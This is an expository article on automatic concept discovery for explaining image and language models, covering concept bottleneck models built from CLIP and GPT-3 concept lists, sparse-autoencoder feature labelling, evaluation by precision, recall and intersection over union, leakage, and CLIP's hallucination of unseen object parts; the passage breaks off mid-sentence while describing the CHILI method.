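# Automatic concept discovery with foundation models, and the problem of hallucinated concepts

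## What concept discovery is and where it can go wrong

Concept discovery is a group of methods for explaining machine-learning models, and the data they work on, through concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "striped", "bone spur" or "written in legal language". Older explanation methods for image classifiers highlight the pixels that weighed most in a decision. A concept-based explanation names the reason, such as fur or ears in an example from *FACE* (2025), a paper on extracting concepts automatically. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, now do much of the naming. Their output is fluent whether or not the concept is there, so a wrong explanation can read as well as a right one.

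*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) motivates concepts with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis together with a model. She may ask whether the model found the joint space too narrow, or whether its grade would change if she told it about a bone spur. An ordinary neural network offers no direct way to answer either question, because between the pixels and the grade it computes only activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction in the space of those numbers, whose strength one can measure on any input. Concept discovery tries to connect features, inputs and predictions to words.

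In early methods, people supplied the concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the activations of single neurons in image networks with Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and materials, mostly pixel by pixel. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) let users define a concept such as "striped" by choosing example images. It then measured the share of zebra photographs for which a small shift of the activations towards those examples would raise the "zebra" score. Both methods can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron gets a low score if it responds to a concept missing from Broden.

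### How foundation models took over the labelling

Hand labelling takes the most work in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into an answer. A radiologist grading a knee x-ray can therefore correct a mistaken "bone spur" score and see how the predicted grade changes. To train such models, Koh and colleagues needed labels for ten clinical variables on more than 36,000 knee x-rays, and for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, on photographs of 200 bird species. The bird labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label.

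CLIP removed the need for annotators. It is a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text together, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image–text pairs. One encoder turns an image $I$ into a vector, another turns a phrase $T$ into a vector in the same space, and the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

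$$S(I,T) = \cos\big(M_{\text{img}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(T)\big).$$

According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), CLIP has become the predominant base for concept bottleneck models. CLIP can score every picture in a dataset against a typed phrase such as "black wings". But the score measures how well the phrase fits the picture as a whole, so a high score does not establish that the picture shows black wings.

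### Three designs

One design starts with a language model writing a list of concepts. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that did this by prompting GPT-3 to "describe what the [CLASS NAME] looks like". A vision-language model then scores every image against every concept, and a small linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores. The same method works on text if a different model does the scoring, and it can also explain an existing classifier instead of building a new one.

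Another design finds the features first and names them afterwards. Single neurons make poor candidates, because many of them fire in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) summarises, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons and so give them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these apart. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries as a code $f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ with many more entries, then rebuilds $x$ from the code. Its training minimises the average of

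$$\|x - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f_{\text{enc}}(x)\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstructions, and the right-hand term pushes most entries of the code to zero, so that a few directions from a large learned dictionary account for each activation. This process uses no words, so the features come out numbered, and a foundation model usually labels each one after looking at the inputs that activate it most. One drawback of Discover-then-Name, a bottleneck model built this way, is that its user cannot set the vocabulary in advance, as Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*.

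The newest design uses neither the list nor the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains an activation verbalizer, a language model that turns an activation vector into a text description. A companion model turns the text back into a vector, and the verbalizer is rewarded when this vector is close to the original. Because the objective measures only reconstruction, it does not directly require the text to be true. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

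### Four errors and two questions

A proposal error occurs when the list of concepts includes one that is not visible in the data or is irrelevant to the task. For example, a language model asked for concepts to classify photographs of water birds might suggest "quacks loudly", which no photograph can show. Debole and colleagues note that irrelevant or non-visual concepts can still affect a model's decisions. CLIP will still give each photograph a score for "quacks loudly", that score may well be higher for ducks, and the classifier can use it. This is a case of leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class beyond what the named concept would carry.

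"Webbed feet" is a reasonable concept for the same classifier, but the system makes a detection error if it reports webbed feet in a picture where the feet are under water. A detection error is reporting a concept as present in a picture when it is absent, or as absent when it is present.

The other two errors concern the inside of a network. In a naming error, a real feature gets a label that does not describe what it responds to, such as "duck" for a feature that responds to water. In an attribution error, the concept is present and correctly named, but the explanation is wrong about how the model uses it. For instance, an explanation might attribute a classification to the water feature when the classifier's output does not depend on that feature.

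"Concept hallucination" in the broad sense covers all four, meaning any report of a concept that does not correspond to what is in the data or in the model. But Kazmierczak and colleagues use the term only for detection errors, which are wrong predictions about whether a concept is present in an image. A low hallucination rate in their sense would not rule out errors in naming or attribution.

Checking whether a concept matches the data takes different evidence from checking whether it matches the model. Careful human annotation of the inputs can settle the first without access to the model's internals. The second can't be settled by annotation alone. It requires activations, to see when a feature fires, and interventions, to see what depends on it. Debole and colleagues describe a bottleneck model that wrongly detects a necktie and then uses it to tell male from female celebrities. The necktie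 score does drive the prediction, so the explanation is correct about the model but wrong about the photograph. The opposite failure is a concept that is clearly in the picture but plays no part in the decision. *FACE* calls faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the model's actual decision process, "often under-examined" in work on concepts.

Neither question is about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues note that swelling can help a model grade arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

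### Duck or water?

Naming errors are the easiest to miss. For example, suppose a feature in an image network fires, meaning its activation passes some threshold, on 45 of 100 photographs.

| Photograph shows | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 40 | 36 |
| Duck on land | 10 | 1 |
| Water, no duck | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |

The strongest activations all come from pictures of ducks on water, so the labels "duck" and "water" fit them equally well. Neither a person nor a language model has a basis for choosing between the two from those pictures alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label as showing raters the inputs with the highest activations and asking whether the description fits. That test would not help here, because raters would accept both labels.

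We can treat each label as a prediction of when the feature fires. Precision is then the share of images containing the concept that also make the feature fire, and recall is the share of firing images that contain the concept. The feature fires on 45 images. "Duck" applies to 50 images, and the feature fires on 37 of them, so its precision is 37/50, or 0.74, and its recall is 37/45, or 0.82. "Water" also applies to 50 images, and the feature fires on 44 of them, so its precision is 0.88 and its recall is 0.98.

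The difference between the two labels' scores comes entirely from twenty photographs. The other eighty show both a duck and water or neither, so the two labels make identical predictions on them, and on those eighty alone each would have a precision of 0.90 and perfect recall. In the remaining twenty, the feature fires on 1 of 10 photographs of ducks on land and 8 of 10 photographs of water without a duck. These groups are small, but if the feature were equally likely to fire in both, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

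Precision and recall each have a blind spot. Oikarinen and colleagues show that rating the strongest inputs amounts to measuring recall alone, and they illustrate the trouble with a neuron that fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" has the same perfect recall as the correct label, "pet". "Dog" has the same perfect precision. A measure that penalises both kinds of mistake is intersection over union, the number of images where concept and firing coincide divided by the number where at least one of them occurs. Applied to the duck photographs, with one label that is too narrow and one that is absurdly broad, it gives:

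| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Duck on water | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Photograph | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

"Photograph" scores highest on recall and "duck on water" on precision. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 such measures. They made a correct concept artificially too narrow in one check and too broad in the other, and looked for a drop in the score. Only five measures, including intersection over union, passed both.

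### The held-out prediction test

A held-out prediction test checks how well a label predicts when a feature is active. A person or model sees only the label and predicts which unseen inputs activate the feature. Comparing these predictions with the recorded activations shows how often they were right. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model sees a label and some sentences with marked words, and judges whether the marks fit the label. For visual features, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has GPT-5.6-Terra pick which of two images activates the feature more, using 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image encoder.

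Labels should be tested on unseen examples because a label may fit only the examples that produced it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles to write and test labels, and has two language models test each other's descriptions instead of their own.

The choice of inputs matters at least as much. A random sample of ordinary photographs would contain few ducks on land, so a test built on it could hardly tell whether a feature responds to ducks or to water. Better tests therefore use contrasting examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds texts on which a similar feature fires but the feature being tested does not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) goes further and has a language model search for counterexamples to the label. The model writes text that contains no reasoning but should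 make a supposed "reasoning" feature fire, and rewords real reasoning so that the feature does not fire.

Even "water" is provisional by this standard. If none of the hundred photographs shows a wet road or a glass roof, "reflective surface" might fit just as well. "Water" might also describe a dozen other features in the same network equally well. McCann (2026) proves in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that the usual detection-style scores do not change when many features share one description, and estimates that the average label supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature.

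A good result on such a test does not establish attribution, since a label may predict perfectly when a feature fires even if the feature does not affect the network's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A network has activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ and outputs $h_2 + h_3$. The activations are $(2, 0, 1)$ on input A and $(0, 0, 0)$ on input B, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The activation $h_1$ separates A from B perfectly but contributes nothing to the output.

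Changing a feature to see whether the output follows, the natural remedy, can also mislead in this network. The direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also distinguishes A from B. If we copy A's component along it into B, B's activations become $(1, 1, 0)$ and the output rises from 0 to 1, as it would if the network's decision depended on that direction. But in the unedited network $h_2$ is zero on both inputs, and the difference in output comes entirely from $h_3$, which the edit did not change.

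## Concept lists written by a language model for an image classifier

Two systems established the design for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) whose concepts come from a language model. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduced LaBo, and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen et al., 2023) introduced Label-free CBM. In both, GPT-3 writes the list of concepts from the class names, and CLIP scores images against them.

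### From a class name to a classifier

Label-free CBM first sends GPT-3 three separate requests for each class: one for the most important features for recognising it, one for the things most commonly seen around it, and one for its superclasses, meaning the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the features included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. The method makes each request twice and pools the answers for all classes into the raw list.

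Five filters then shorten the list. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Filter removes concepts that | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| are longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| are too similar to a class name | "a cat", "cars", "truck driver" | 164 |
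| are too similar to another concept | "4 wheels" (the list keeps "four wheels") | 154 |
| get low CLIP scores even on their five best images | "a mechanic", "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| the bottleneck fails to learn | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

Similarity is the cosine between text vectors, with a cut-off of 0.85 for class names and 0.9 for duplicates. Only the last two filters use the images, through CLIP. They rightly removed "a mechanic" and "a bed", but they also removed "legs" from a dataset with horses, deer and dogs, and "a wheel" from one with cars and trucks.

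The next step builds the bottleneck on top of an existing image network, the backbone, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. A matrix $W_c$ turns that vector into concept scores, $W_c f(x)$. At first these scores mean nothing. To tie score $i$ to its concept, training compares two lists of numbers: $q_i$, the score on every training image, and $p_i$, CLIP's score for the concept's phrase on the same images. With both lists rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (written $\bar q_i$ and $\bar p_i$), training adjusts $W_c$ to maximise

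$$\text{sim}(p_i, q_i) = \frac{\bar q_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_i^{\,3}}{\|\bar q_i^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar p_i^{\,3}\|}.$$

Cubing each entry separately gives the highest-scoring images most of the influence. The fifth filter drops any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images. The score called "four wheels" approximates CLIP's response to those words, so any mistake CLIP makes about wheels passes into the bottleneck.

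A final linear layer $W_F$ predicts the class from the concept scores. Its training penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Each concept contributes its weight times its score, and an absent concept can count too. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the lack of "a rosy breast" also favoured the right answer. A user can also correct the model by hand. In one example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, and setting the score for "a hat" to zero changed the answer to "strainer".

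| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Ordinary network | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but at the time they made a strong case for the method, because the bottleneck lowered accuracy by only two to five percentage points and was the first to reach the scale of ImageNet. The bird list is short because it comes only from the request for features.

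LaBo collects far more text. Five prompts ask GPT-3 what a class looks like and about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, until there are 500 sentences per class. A smaller language model cuts these into phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest", and string matching takes out the class names. From the candidate phrases $S_y$ for class $y$, LaBo then picks a subset $C_y$, of 50 phrases by default, that scores well on

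$$\mathcal{F}(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c).$$

$D(c)$ is high when CLIP's scores for phrase $c$ are concentrated on a few classes, so the first sum favours phrases that separate classes. The function $\phi$ measures how similar two phrases are, so the right-hand sum favours a varied subset that contains a near match for every candidate. Neither sum measures whether a phrase is true of the pictures. CLIP's scores then go straight into a linear layer with no sparsity constraint, which uses 50,000 phrases on ImageNet.

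Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% over eleven datasets and the probe averaged 51.7%. With all the training data, the probe led by 87.4% to 85.7%. GPT-3's knowledge evidently helps when images are scarce, but the wording hardly matters once they are plentiful. In that case, picking phrases at random from the candidates lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing the largest GPT-3 with one about 65 times smaller changed ImageNet accuracy from 83.97% to 83.96%.

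### What ends up on the lists

Each phrase in this table had one of the three largest weights for its class in a trained LaBo model, so the classifier did use these phrases.

| Class | Concept | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | "large bed in the back for carrying cargo" | Describes a truck |
| Frog | "popular pet because it is easy to care for" | Not visible |
| Barbeton daisy | "named after the city of barberton" | Not visible |
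| Barbeton daisy | "scientific name for the flower is taraxacum officinal" | Not visible, and the plant is a dandelion |
| Railway, from above | "tramline" that "runs along the length of the court" | Describes a sports court |

The phrase about a cargo bed for the horse class may have come from the list for trucks, since the classifier can give any phrase weight for any class. The other errors seem to be GPT-3's own. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports similar problems in Label-free CBM, whose concepts include "loud music" and "location".

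Some concepts restate the class. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off all five filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" in CIFAR-10 were on "cars", "car" and "a car". An explanation built on these would be circular. LaBo's string matching lets such concepts through more easily than a similarity threshold does. For one bird photograph, Srivastava and colleagues list "closely related to the goldfinch" as the concept with the largest contribution in LaBo. The dataset's goldfinch classes are "American Goldfinch" and "European Goldfinch", so a search for the full name would miss it.

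To see how common such errors were, Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers check the five top-weighted concepts for each of 20 classes per dataset. The workers marked about 5% as non-visual and 8% as nonsensical, and a further 10% contained words they did not know. For each concept, they also looked at ten images of the class and chose those that the phrase described, which averaged 24%. This is low for the concepts the classifier weights most heavily, although low-resolution images explain part of it, and a phrase can be true of a species without fitting every photograph of it.

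This happens because GPT-3 receives only a class name and a request, without the images or the classifier. It therefore writes what is generally known about the class, and much of what people write about daisies concerns their plant family and the origin of their name. When a name has two meanings, GPT-3 may use the wrong one. "Bishop of Llandaff" is a flower in one of the datasets, but GPT-3 described a bishop until Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt.

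Concept lists written from general knowledge also have gaps. Oikarinen and colleagues trace some of their model's mistakes to missing concepts, such as the fine patterns that separate two species of snake and are hard to put into words. A better language model would make fewer factual errors, but its concepts would still be guesses about what these particular photographs show, and it would have no information about which properties an existing classifier uses.

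Accuracy is a poor indicator of these problems. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none, even though removing the filters brought "cars" and "a bed" back among its concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list a second time. The two lists gave similar accuracy, 71.89% and 71.95%, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably. Someone reading an explanation from one run could not tell that another run might give different reasons.

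### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

An image classifier can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless or unrelated to the images. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) tested phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. On the bird dataset, 512 of these phrases classified as well as 512 attributes written by GPT-3, but with only 64, the random phrases did far worse. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) built one bottleneck from strings such as "hboxpfschan" and another from the vocabulary of Roman law. Both reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet.

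A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose an image vector has just two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the sign of $z_1 - z_2$ separates ducks from geese. Two nonsense concepts happen to have the scores

$$c_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad c_2 = z_1 + 2z_2.$$

Neither score is related to ducks, but $3c_1 - 2c_2 = z_1 - z_2$, so a linear layer with weights 3 and −2 recovers the original classifier exactly. The concept scores only express the image vector in other coordinates, and the last layer reverses that change.

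Real image vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the argument is the same. Let $z$ have $d$ entries, and let $W_c$ be a matrix of $k$ random directions, one per concept, so that the scores are $W_c z$. If $k \geq d$, random directions almost surely span the whole space. A matrix $W_c^{+}$ then exists with $W_c^{+} W_c z = z$, and any linear classifier $w^\top z + b$ equals

$$\big(w^\top W_c^{+}\big)\,(W_c z) + b,$$

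which is a linear classifier on the concept scores. Nothing has been lost.

With fewer concepts than entries, some of the image vector does go missing. Srivastava and colleagues prove that for directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the expected squared error $E(k)$ of the best approximation satisfies

$$E(k) \leq \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

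where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $z$. The factor $1 - k/d$ has a simple origin. A random set of $k$ directions captures on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, because no direction is special, and the rest is out of reach. So the bound falls in a straight line as the list grows and reaches zero at $k = d$.

Text vectors are not Gaussian. Phrases about birds point in similar directions, so a list of them may need more than $d$ phrases to span the space. But the exact result for $k \geq d$ needs only $d$ linearly independent directions, whatever words they came from. Label-free CBM's ImageNet list had 4,505 concepts for a backbone whose vectors have 2,048 entries.

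Tapli and colleagues call this weakness a collapse. In Label-free CBM the prediction is $W_F W_c f(x)$, and the product of the two matrices is a single matrix $W$, so the model is a linear probe on the backbone. They conclude that the concept layer is redundant, which is slightly too strong, because each classifier in $W$ must be a combination of the concept directions. A short concept list therefore restricts the model, as does a final layer limited to a few concepts per class.

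Their remedy puts a non-linear layer between the image vector and the concept scores, so the matrices no longer merge. This probably does not close the gap completely, because the new layer learns to reproduce the scores of a vision-language model, and a long enough list of those scores preserves that model's image vector by the same algebra.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check on the list before any training. It turns the concept scores for an image into shares $c'_1, \dots, c'_K$ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy,

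$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} c'_j \log c'_j .$$

Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out for each image, whereas random strings tend to give flatter scores. This makes entropy an easy way to spot an irrelevant list. But it only measures how selective the scores are, and a false concept can also produce selective scores, like the cargo bed on the horse.

### Counting the concepts a class uses

Srivastava and colleagues take the length of the list as the thing to control. Their number of effective concepts, or NEC, is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. If class $i$ uses $n_i$ concepts in this sense, and there are $C$ classes,

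$$\text{NEC} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_C}{C}.$$

They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, since five concepts are few enough for a person to read. The next table compares the models' accuracies at that setting, all with the same CLIP image encoder as the backbone. VLG-CBM is their own model, which learns its concepts from the output of an object detector.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
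|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

At an NEC of 5, the methods differ much more in accuracy than they did with long concept lists. On ImageNet, LaBo is only six points better than random directions. The method from *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* did worse than random directions on all four datasets, with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Its final layer connects every class to every concept, so at an NEC of 5 it has to use the same five concepts for all 1,000 classes.

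However, a small NEC does not always prevent leakage. In another experiment, the backbone had already been trained to recognise the 200 bird species. Five random directions per class gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. The backbone's features already separate the species, and even a few random mixtures of those features keep much of that separation. A bottleneck's accuracy at NEC 5 therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of random directions on the same backbone.

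Papers often explain a decision by showing the five concepts that contributed most to it, however many concepts the model uses. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class in models trained on birds and checked how many predictions changed. The figure was 49% for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo. In those cases the five heaviest concepts did not account for the prediction, so a top-five list is an attribution error even if every concept on it is visible in the picture. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, as expected for a model trained to use about five concepts per class.

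### Asking a detector where the concept is

VLG-CBM tries to improve the list by requiring that each concept be located in at least one training image. It gets candidate concepts from GPT-3 in the same way as Label-free CBM, then passes each training image and the concepts written for its class to Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text. The detector returns boxes, each with a concept and a confidence score. VLG-CBM keeps the boxes with confidence above 0.15 and deletes every concept that has no remaining box in any training image. The remaining boxes provide yes-or-no labels for whether a concept appears in an image, and the concept layer learns to predict these labels instead of CLIP's scores. Some training images are cropped to a single box so that the layer learns to associate the concept with that region.

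VLG-CBM's explanations are clearer than Label-free CBM's. For example, it based one bird prediction on a "black and white striped head" and a "black v on the back". Under 1% of its top-five reasons were negated concepts such as "NOT a red crest", compared with 23% for Label-free CBM. Crowdworkers who compared the two models' explanations only slightly preferred VLG-CBM's, giving an average score of 3.33 on a scale where 3 is a tie.

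When checked against human annotations of the bird photographs, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of its positive labels were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.20 reduced the share it found to 87% without making the labels more precise. Deleting concepts that never get a box is a lenient test, because one false detection in the training set is enough to keep a concept on the list. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) note in *Concepts Worth Having* that concepts labelled by vision-language models tend to be less accurate than those learned from expert labels.

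A less obvious weakness is that the detector looks only for concepts on the list for the image's own class. If GPT-3 wrote "black wings" for crows but not for cormorants, every cormorant gets the label "no black wings", even if its wings are black. The concept labels then carry information about the class from the start. How much this matters in practice is unclear. Debole and colleagues found that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on a dataset of simple shapes but leaked heavily on photographs of celebrities.

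Two criteria introduced in 2026 are stricter. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, explain an existing classifier instead of training a new one. GPT-4o writes the candidates, and a more recent language model does not make the proposal step safe: for the golden retriever, it suggested "floppy ears" and "black nose" but also "friendly expression". GroundedSAM, a segmentation model, then tries to outline each concept in the images of its class. If $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of images of class $c$, and $\text{SM}_k(x)$ is the region outlined for concept $k$ in image $x$, the occurrence rate is

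$$\frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{D}_c : \text{SM}_k(x) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|\mathcal{D}_c|},$$

the share of the images in which the model finds the concept at all. ConEx requires at least 15%. Spatial coverage compares the outlined concept regions, taken together, with the outline of the whole object, using intersection over union, and must reach 20%. After both filters, 348 concepts remained for the birds, 189 for a dataset of dog breeds and 3,602 for ImageNet.

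Elisha and colleagues found a trade-off in setting the thresholds when they tested how well the resulting explanations identified the regions that drive the classifier's predictions. Requiring 40% on both criteria left only 1,022 ImageNet concepts and made the explanations worse, probably because it removed useful concepts. Lowering the requirements to 5% and 10% let in noise and also made the explanations worse. The filter may matter little for other purposes. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses the same two criteria to choose concepts that guide a network's training, but makes filtering optional because unfiltered lists also perform well.

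Tapli and colleagues point out that grounding excludes concepts with no outline, such as context or the relation between two objects, and these can be essential to recognising a scene. Better detectors will not remove this limitation.

A concept can pass both ConEx criteria without playing any part in the classifier's decision. The occurrence rate and the coverage depend on the photographs, the segmentation model and the class, and on the classifier at most through its predicted label. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them and ignores their eyes, "blue eyes" could still easily pass, since huskies often have them and they fall within the dog's area of the image.

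The coverage rule could even count against the correct explanation. Suppose the dog fills 100 units of the picture and the outlined concepts cover 60 of them, giving a coverage of 0.60. Adding "snow", which fills 300 units outside the dog, lowers the coverage to 60/400, or 0.15, which is below the threshold. A filter that favours concepts on the object will tend to give explanations that look sensible, which may be most misleading when the classifier is not behaving sensibly.

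ConEx therefore measures use in a separate step. It blanks out the region of concept $k$ and records the relative fall in the probability $p_c$ of the class,

$$1 - \frac{p_c(\text{image with } k \text{ blanked out})}{p_c(\text{original image})},$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the husky classifier, blanking the eyes should change little, and the explanation would give "blue eyes" a low weight. This is evidence about the model that no filter on the list can supply. But it is evidence about a region, not about the words attached to it. If the probability does fall when the eyes disappear, the classifier may be using their colour, their shape or simply the presence of a face, and to single out "blue" one would have to change the colour and leave the rest of the eye alone.

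## When CLIP reports object parts that are not in the picture

A photograph of a cat may or may not show its tail, so a bottleneck with the concept "tail" needs a score that separates the two cases. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's scores can do this. They describe concept hallucinations, in which a model infers a part from its context when the part is out of view.

### Cats with and without tails

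Each test uses a triplet of two classes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a concept $k$ that goes with $c_1$ but not with $c_2$. In one triplet, $c_1$ is "tiger cat", $c_2$ is "gondola" and $k$ is "tail". Kazmierczak and colleagues drew three random groups of images: tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. They averaged CLIP's score for the concept within each group and repeated the draw ten times per triplet. A draw counts as a failure if the average score is higher for the cats without a visible tail than for the cats with one. If the scores were unrelated to whether a tail is visible, about half the draws would fail.

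They used ten triplets from ImageNet, ten from the CUB bird photographs and nine from MonumAI, a set of 908 pictures of monuments in four architectural styles. One MonumAI triplet concerns trefoil arches, which are a feature of Gothic buildings but not Baroque ones. The scores below are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | First class, part present | First class, part absent | Second class | Failure rate |
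|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

Within a class, CLIP's average score for a part was almost the same whether or not the part was visible (a difference of 0.17 on ImageNet, 0.07 on MonumAI and −0.03 on the birds). In classes that don't have the part, the score was lower by 4.36, 1.38 and 2.88, respectively. The score for "tail" therefore depends far more on whether the picture shows a kind of thing that has a tail than on whether a tail is visible.

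The large gap between classes is expected, since a gondola looks very different from a cat, but the tiny gap within a class is a problem. It means the score for a part barely changes when the part is hidden. If a classifier uses "long tail" to recognise an orchard oriole, an oriole whose tail is out of the frame would get nearly the same score. The explanation would then cite a part that nobody can see, and the score would leak information about the species.

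### Splitting the score by attention head

CHILI, the fix that Kazmierczak and colleagues propose, is meant to separate the part of CLIP's score that comes from the object from the part that comes from its surroundings. It relies on the structure of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. Another token, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and its final value becomes the image vector.

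Each of the $L$ layers adds two terms to the class token. One comes from $H$ attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the other from a small feed-forward network. Since the layers only add, the image vector is a sum,

$$M_{\text{img}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\text{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}},$$

where $Z^0$ holds the starting values of the tokens, $\text{MSA}^l$ and $\text{MLP}^l$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network in layer $l$, and $P$ is a final projection.

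The attention term splits further. Head $h$ in layer $l$ takes a vector $v_i^{l,h}$ from each token $i$, multiplies it by an attention weight $a_i^{l,h}$ and applies a linear map $W^{l,h}$. Token $i$ therefore contributes

$$m_{i,l,h} = P\,W^{l,h}\big(a_i^{l,h} v_i^{l,h}\big)$$

to the image vector. Apart from a scaling factor, the CLIP score is the inner product of the image vector and the text vector, and the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products. Hence

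$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h} + \epsilon, \qquad A_{i,l,h} = \langle m_{i,l,h},\, M_{\text{text}}(T)\rangle .$$

The remainder $\epsilon$ contains the starting value and the feed-forward terms. For any phrase, each head has a map $A_{l,h}$ showing how much each patch adds to the score.

CHILI first smooths each map with a median filter, $f_m$, which removes isolated spikes. Such spikes are common in vision transformers and tend to hold information about the whole image, not about the patch where they sit. The method then marks the patches above the map's average and compares them with a known outline $G$ of the concept. The head's weight is

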